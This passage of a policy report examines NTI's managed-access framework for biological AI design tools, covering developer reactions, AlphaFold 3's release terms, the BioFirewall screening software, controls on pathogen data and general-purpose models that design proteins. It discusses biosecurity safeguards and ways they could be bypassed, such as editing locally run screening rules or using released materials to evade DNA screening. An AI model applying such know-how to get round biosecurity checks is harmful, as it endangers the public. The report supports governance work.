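Feldman and colleagues expect little extra work for researchers, who would usually make a single request. The burden on institutions could be heavier. EBRC considered involving biosafety staff in DNA orders and noted that these staff may lack the time, or the expertise to judge particular sequences. 王 reports that Esvelt expects the new US policy on DNA orders to add a great deal to biosafety officers' work. Vouching for AI users would probably fall partly on the same people.

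Feldman and colleagues accept that a government could set up a front institution and that a patient insider might avoid detection. They also say that their scheme can't work for open-source tools. Its second and third tiers also wouldn't work once an approved user had downloaded a model under NTI's framework.

The two proposals could still be combined. A host using NTI's levels could accept an institution's endorsement as one way to pass the checks at levels 3 and 4, and offer other ways to applicants whose institutions are too new or too small to vouch for them.

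## How have tool developers and critics responded?

Few developers have said publicly what they think of the framework. The 2024 interviews by Carter and colleagues, which included people who build biodesign tools, are better evidence of developers' attitudes.

### Openness in universities, secrecy in companies

Sharing source code is a very strong norm in parts of academic protein design, and researchers there are suspicious of attempts to restrict tools. They have practical reasons, since an open release encourages people to use a tool, lets other scientists check the results, and keeps the tool available after funding ends and its developers move on. Some interviewees wanted to share code early so that others could find bugs. A few thought a detailed written account of the method might be enough without the code.

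Other interviewees saw advantages in keeping a tool closed, such as protecting intellectual property they might want to commercialize. One noted that biologists often want to test a model's designs in the laboratory before publishing, and that withholding the model gives them time to finish. Drug companies often don't share the tools they build or fine-tune for their own products.

Withholding a tool does not amount to support for managed access. A company may withhold a harmless tool because its competitors would find it useful, and a biologist who withholds a model until publication may then release it to everyone.

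The academic norm was strong enough to change Google DeepMind's plans for AlphaFold 3. In May 2024, *Nature* published the paper on the model without requiring the company to release the source code. Google DeepMind launched a free web server for non-commercial researchers alongside the paper. Researchers criticized both the journal and the company, and *Nature*'s editors issued a statement about their decision. After the criticism, Google DeepMind promised to release the weights and the code needed to run the model, and academic users could get both by November.

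In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) cite this as a case in which pressure from researchers weakened a tool's protections. But NTI's framework might not have required those protections. Carter and Butchello don't assign AlphaFold 3 a level, but their level 1 example is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules, which is close to what AlphaFold 3 does. If AlphaFold 3 also belongs at level 1, Google DeepMind's current terms are stricter than the framework recommends.

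### Responses to the framework itself

Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the Morgridge Institute for Research commented on the framework before publication. NTI listed him as a speaker at the launch, with Carter and Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which works on DNA screening. The announcement doesn't give his opinion of the framework. His comments and his agreement to speak suggest interest, but they don't commit him to using the framework for his own models.

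The same applies to the other participants from organisations that build or host tools, such as the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the biotechnology company Asimov. The participant list includes nobody from Google DeepMind, from EvolutionaryScale, which built the protein model ESM3, or from the Arc Institute, which helped build Evo. When NTI released the framework, Yassif said that developers "want to do the right thing", but this is NTI's view of developers rather than a response from them.

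The most substantial academic response came from Stephen Turner (2026), in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*. Turner, who is at the University of Virginia and sits on promotion and tenure committees, called the framework "a great paper" but thought it overlooked how universities reward their staff. He writes that it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software as well as journal articles, and that most still wouldn't give similar credit for a tool released under managed access. Because of this and the cost of hosting, he worries that academic laboratories, where he thinks most of the latest models are developed, won't adopt the recommendations.

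Carter and Butchello discuss pressure from journals and funders, and they recommend free or cheap computing for developers who manage access, but they don't mention promotion. Their proposed platforms might help a little, because developers could track how many people used a tool and show the figures to a promotion committee. But neither NTI nor a platform can ensure that the committee would regard those figures as an achievement.

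### Similar schemes that came first

Several organisations already restrict access in ways that resemble the framework, but they did not base their restrictions on it. Google DeepMind set its terms for AlphaFold 3 more than a year before the framework was published. EvolutionaryScale was already offering ESM3 through an API, with a smaller version openly available for academic research. Carter and Butchello cite both as precedents and note that companies often consider misuse as well as their commercial interests when deciding how to provide access.

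The vaccine funder CEPI had also committed to a platform for its biological AI tools before NTI published the framework, so CEPI's plans can't count as a response to it. The two efforts are still connected, since three CEPI employees took part in NTI's project and Carter has worked on projects with CEPI.

A scheme that Microsoft and IBBIS announced in October 2025 is closer to the framework because its main purpose is security. It covers data and tools from a study of whether AI could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA screening would miss them. Updated screening software caught an average of 72% of the redesigned proteins and 97% of those most likely to work, according to NTI. The study's materials could still help someone probe or evade the screening, so Microsoft and IBBIS give different users different levels of access. The scheme shows that developers can manage access for security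 reasons, but it covers only one study's materials and predates the framework.

Some of the necessary software is already in common use. On Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, a developer can require users to register and accept a licence. That is close to a level 2 check, although the developer would still need to confirm each user's affiliation.

### BioFirewall

One project builds directly on NTI's work. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) cites both the 2024 paper and the framework, and describes open-source software by researchers at the Vellore Institute of Technology in India. The software checks plans for editing the human genome, including plans made by AI agents. It looks at what the edit would insert and where, its type and size, and whether future generations could inherit it. It then allows the plan, refuses it or flags it for review. It also produces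 a signed record of the design and can give different users different levels of access.

Ali and colleagues describe BioFirewall as the first implementation, to their knowledge, of all the guardrails NTI recommends for the design stage. They leave out the hardest part of managed access, deciding who qualifies. BioFirewall has a "pluggable hook" where an outside authority could supply users' credentials, and whoever runs the software assigns the access tiers. BioFirewall is aimed at hazards in human genome editing and leaves the screening of pathogen sequences to DNA companies.

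The test results are preliminary. BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which would put the false refusal rate below about 1% if the plans were independent. But all 288 came from three templates, and if each template counts as only one independent case, the upper limit rises to 63%. In another test, a classifier caught 72% of stand-ins for harmful sequences while wrongly flagging about 1% of harmless ones, but the released software uses a simpler method.

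BioFirewall also depends on the kind of control managed access is supposed to provide, because its security model assumes that an attacker can't change the screening rules. Someone who runs the open-source version on their own computer can change them, so the software would offer more protection if it ran on a host's computers.

### The tiers and platform NTI promised

NTI's own follow-up has been slower. At the launch, NTI said only that it would explore building a demonstration platform. A month later, Yassif wrote that NTI would define clear risk tiers and work with partners to develop the platform.

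There is no sign that NTI had delivered either by the autumn. On 17 September Jake Jordan, its vice president for biological policy, was still calling the document a "proposed framework". He listed it with two other products, a design standard for recording how a sequence was made and a method for screening what users enter into protein design tools. Those two products could help the host of a managed platform but would not help a developer choose between levels 2 and 3.

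### What if the tools are already open?

Managed access can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and most biological AI tools have no safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 tools in which only 3%, or about 11, had any. The report contrasts AlphaProteo, a protein design model that Google DeepMind restricts to selected researchers, with ConoDL, whose weights are openly available.

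The survey doesn't show that the other 97% need safeguards. Carter and Butchello expect most tools to be at the two lower levels, and they wouldn't restrict level 1 tools. The share of level 3 and 4 tools with safeguards would be a more useful figure, but nobody has assigned NTI's levels to a large sample of tools. The Global Risk Index comes closest, and more than half of its high-concern tools were fully open.

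NTI's best reply is that the framework is mainly for future models. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, according to Chan and colleagues. If new models keep overtaking old ones, restricting the most capable models could matter even though their predecessors remain available.

This reply works only when a new model is clearly better than the open alternatives at something dangerous. Otherwise the checks would inconvenience honest users while malicious users downloaded the next-best model. The framework partly allows for this by treating new experimental data as a reason for a higher level, but it doesn't require developers to compare their tool with what is already public. Adding that comparison would help them avoid restrictions that achieve little.

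### Would it be better to control the data?

Even if a developer keeps a model private, someone else may be able to build an equivalent. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) pointed out that biological design tools need less computing to train than large language models and are often open source, so rules written for language models may suit them poorly. Some of these tools have since become much larger. The biggest version of Evo 2 was trained on about 9.3 trillion units of genetic sequence, and the cost of training at that scale would deter many imitators. Smaller, more specialized models are easier to copy if their training data are public.

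Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, would therefore control the most worrying new data before AI developers can obtain them. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could learn:

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
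| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and stability, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical countermeasures, in viruses likely to infect humans |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, in variants of viruses that could cause human pandemics |

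BDL-0 data would stay open, and controls would tighten with each level. For especially sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure computing environment and receive only results that had passed a check. They couldn't take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. The restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because scientists would need to share data quickly.

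The evidence that training data matter is stronger now than when Carter and colleagues examined the question in 2024. Bloomfield and colleagues report that ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left out viral proteins. Evo 2, whose developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. When some of the same researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses, it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at identifying SARS-CoV-2 variants that escape immunity.

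The Evo 2 experiment also shows a limit of the proposal. The missing data made a difference, but outsiders could put them back. Many viral sequences are already public, and Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only new data. Chan and colleagues call the fine-tuned model's ability to spot immune escape modest. They also cite tests in which ESM3 often reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial information, even though its developers had removed sensitive sequences from its training data.

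Controls on new data would help most if dangerous abilities depend on experiments that nobody has done yet, such as large studies of how mutations change a virus's behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues think these abilities probably do, but acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from ordinary sequences, the levels will need revision.

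Turner sees the two proposals as complementary, and their supporters overlap. Berke, Moritz Hanke, Jassi Pannu and Toby Webster co-wrote the paper and contributed to NTI's framework, and NTI also supports managed access to data. Still, the proposals could lead to different decisions about a particular model. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that releasing some models openly is less worrying if hazardous data are hard to get. A developer who relied on that protection might publish weights that NTI's framework would restrict.

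### General-purpose models that design proteins

People may no longer need a biological AI tool to design a new protein. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, autonomously designed new proteins that bind to a target, and that laboratory experiments validated them. They also describe CRISPR-GPT, a system built on a language model that plans gene-editing experiments and has helped junior researchers carry them out successfully.

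NTI's definition of biological AI tools covers models trained on biological data for biological purposes, so it leaves out general-purpose models such as Claude. Even if a developer followed the framework fully, a user could still get a comparable design from a chatbot.

The gap is smaller than it first appears. Companies that run general-purpose models on their own servers can already monitor users and refuse requests. AI agents built on these models can use specialist biological tools, so restricting the riskiest tools could still limit what some agents can do. That protection will weaken if general-purpose models can do the same work without the tools, and it is already weak where the tools are openly available.

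Some general-purpose models also face legal requirements that biological AI tools generally don't. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that companies have a lot of discretion over how they do this. Companies have also evaluated trusted access programmes less consistently than standard releases. These programmes may give selected users abilities that the public version withholds, so the gap is in managed access, which NTI's framework addresses for specialist tools.

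Open general-purpose models are harder to deal with. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) notes that people can download and modify such models and run them without any company watching. NTI could extend its levels to cover them, but that would not settle what to do about copies already in circulation.

### Who would have to comply?

A voluntary scheme will mostly attract developers who already care about biosecurity. Developers who think the risk is exaggerated, or who need an open release to get a paper published, can ignore it. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues more broadly that voluntary safeguards aren't enough for AI and biosecurity, and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis.

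Sherwood-Randall and colleagues discuss NTI's framework in detail and propose making much of it compulsory in the United States. They want Congress to require binding national standards for classifying biological AI tools and managing access to them, drawing on both NTI's proposal and the data levels. Developers of the most advanced design tools would have to document the risks before releasing weights or allowing unrestricted fine-tuning. Federal agencies would set mandatory standards for releasing weights and training code.

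The government would also provide a secure platform for hosting and monitoring tools, which would spare small laboratories much of the expense. Hosts would keep logs and have procedures for responding to suspicious activity, including human review, suspension and referral to the authorities.

This is the most developed endorsement of NTI's approach so far, but it isn't fully independent. Beth Cameron, a contributing author, took part in NTI's project. The advisers included Ernest Moniz, who was NTI's co-chair and chief executive when it published the 2024 paper.

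Binding rules would reach American developers who would otherwise ignore the framework, but they would be less effective against tools built abroad. A law would also need clearer boundaries than the framework provides. A developer can use guidance that says new data "might warrant" a high level, but a regulator would struggle to enforce it. The defined tiers that NTI promised would help with this.

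Carter and Butchello call for incentives rather than legal requirements. NTI has gone further on synthetic DNA, where it wants Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded research. One reason may be that DNA companies have years of experience checking customers, while developers of biological AI tools have little. Mandatory rules would be easier to write after a few platforms had tried the checks and published what went wrong.

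Liability could put pressure on developers in the meantime. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues doubt that existing American law on civil damages is enough by itself, but they see a role for it alongside safety requirements. One option they discuss is strict liability, under which a developer could owe damages even after taking reasonable care, as the keeper of a wild animal can. In October 2026, NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* urged insurers, lawyers and biosecurity specialists to work together on preventing harm and deciding who is responsible when it occurs.
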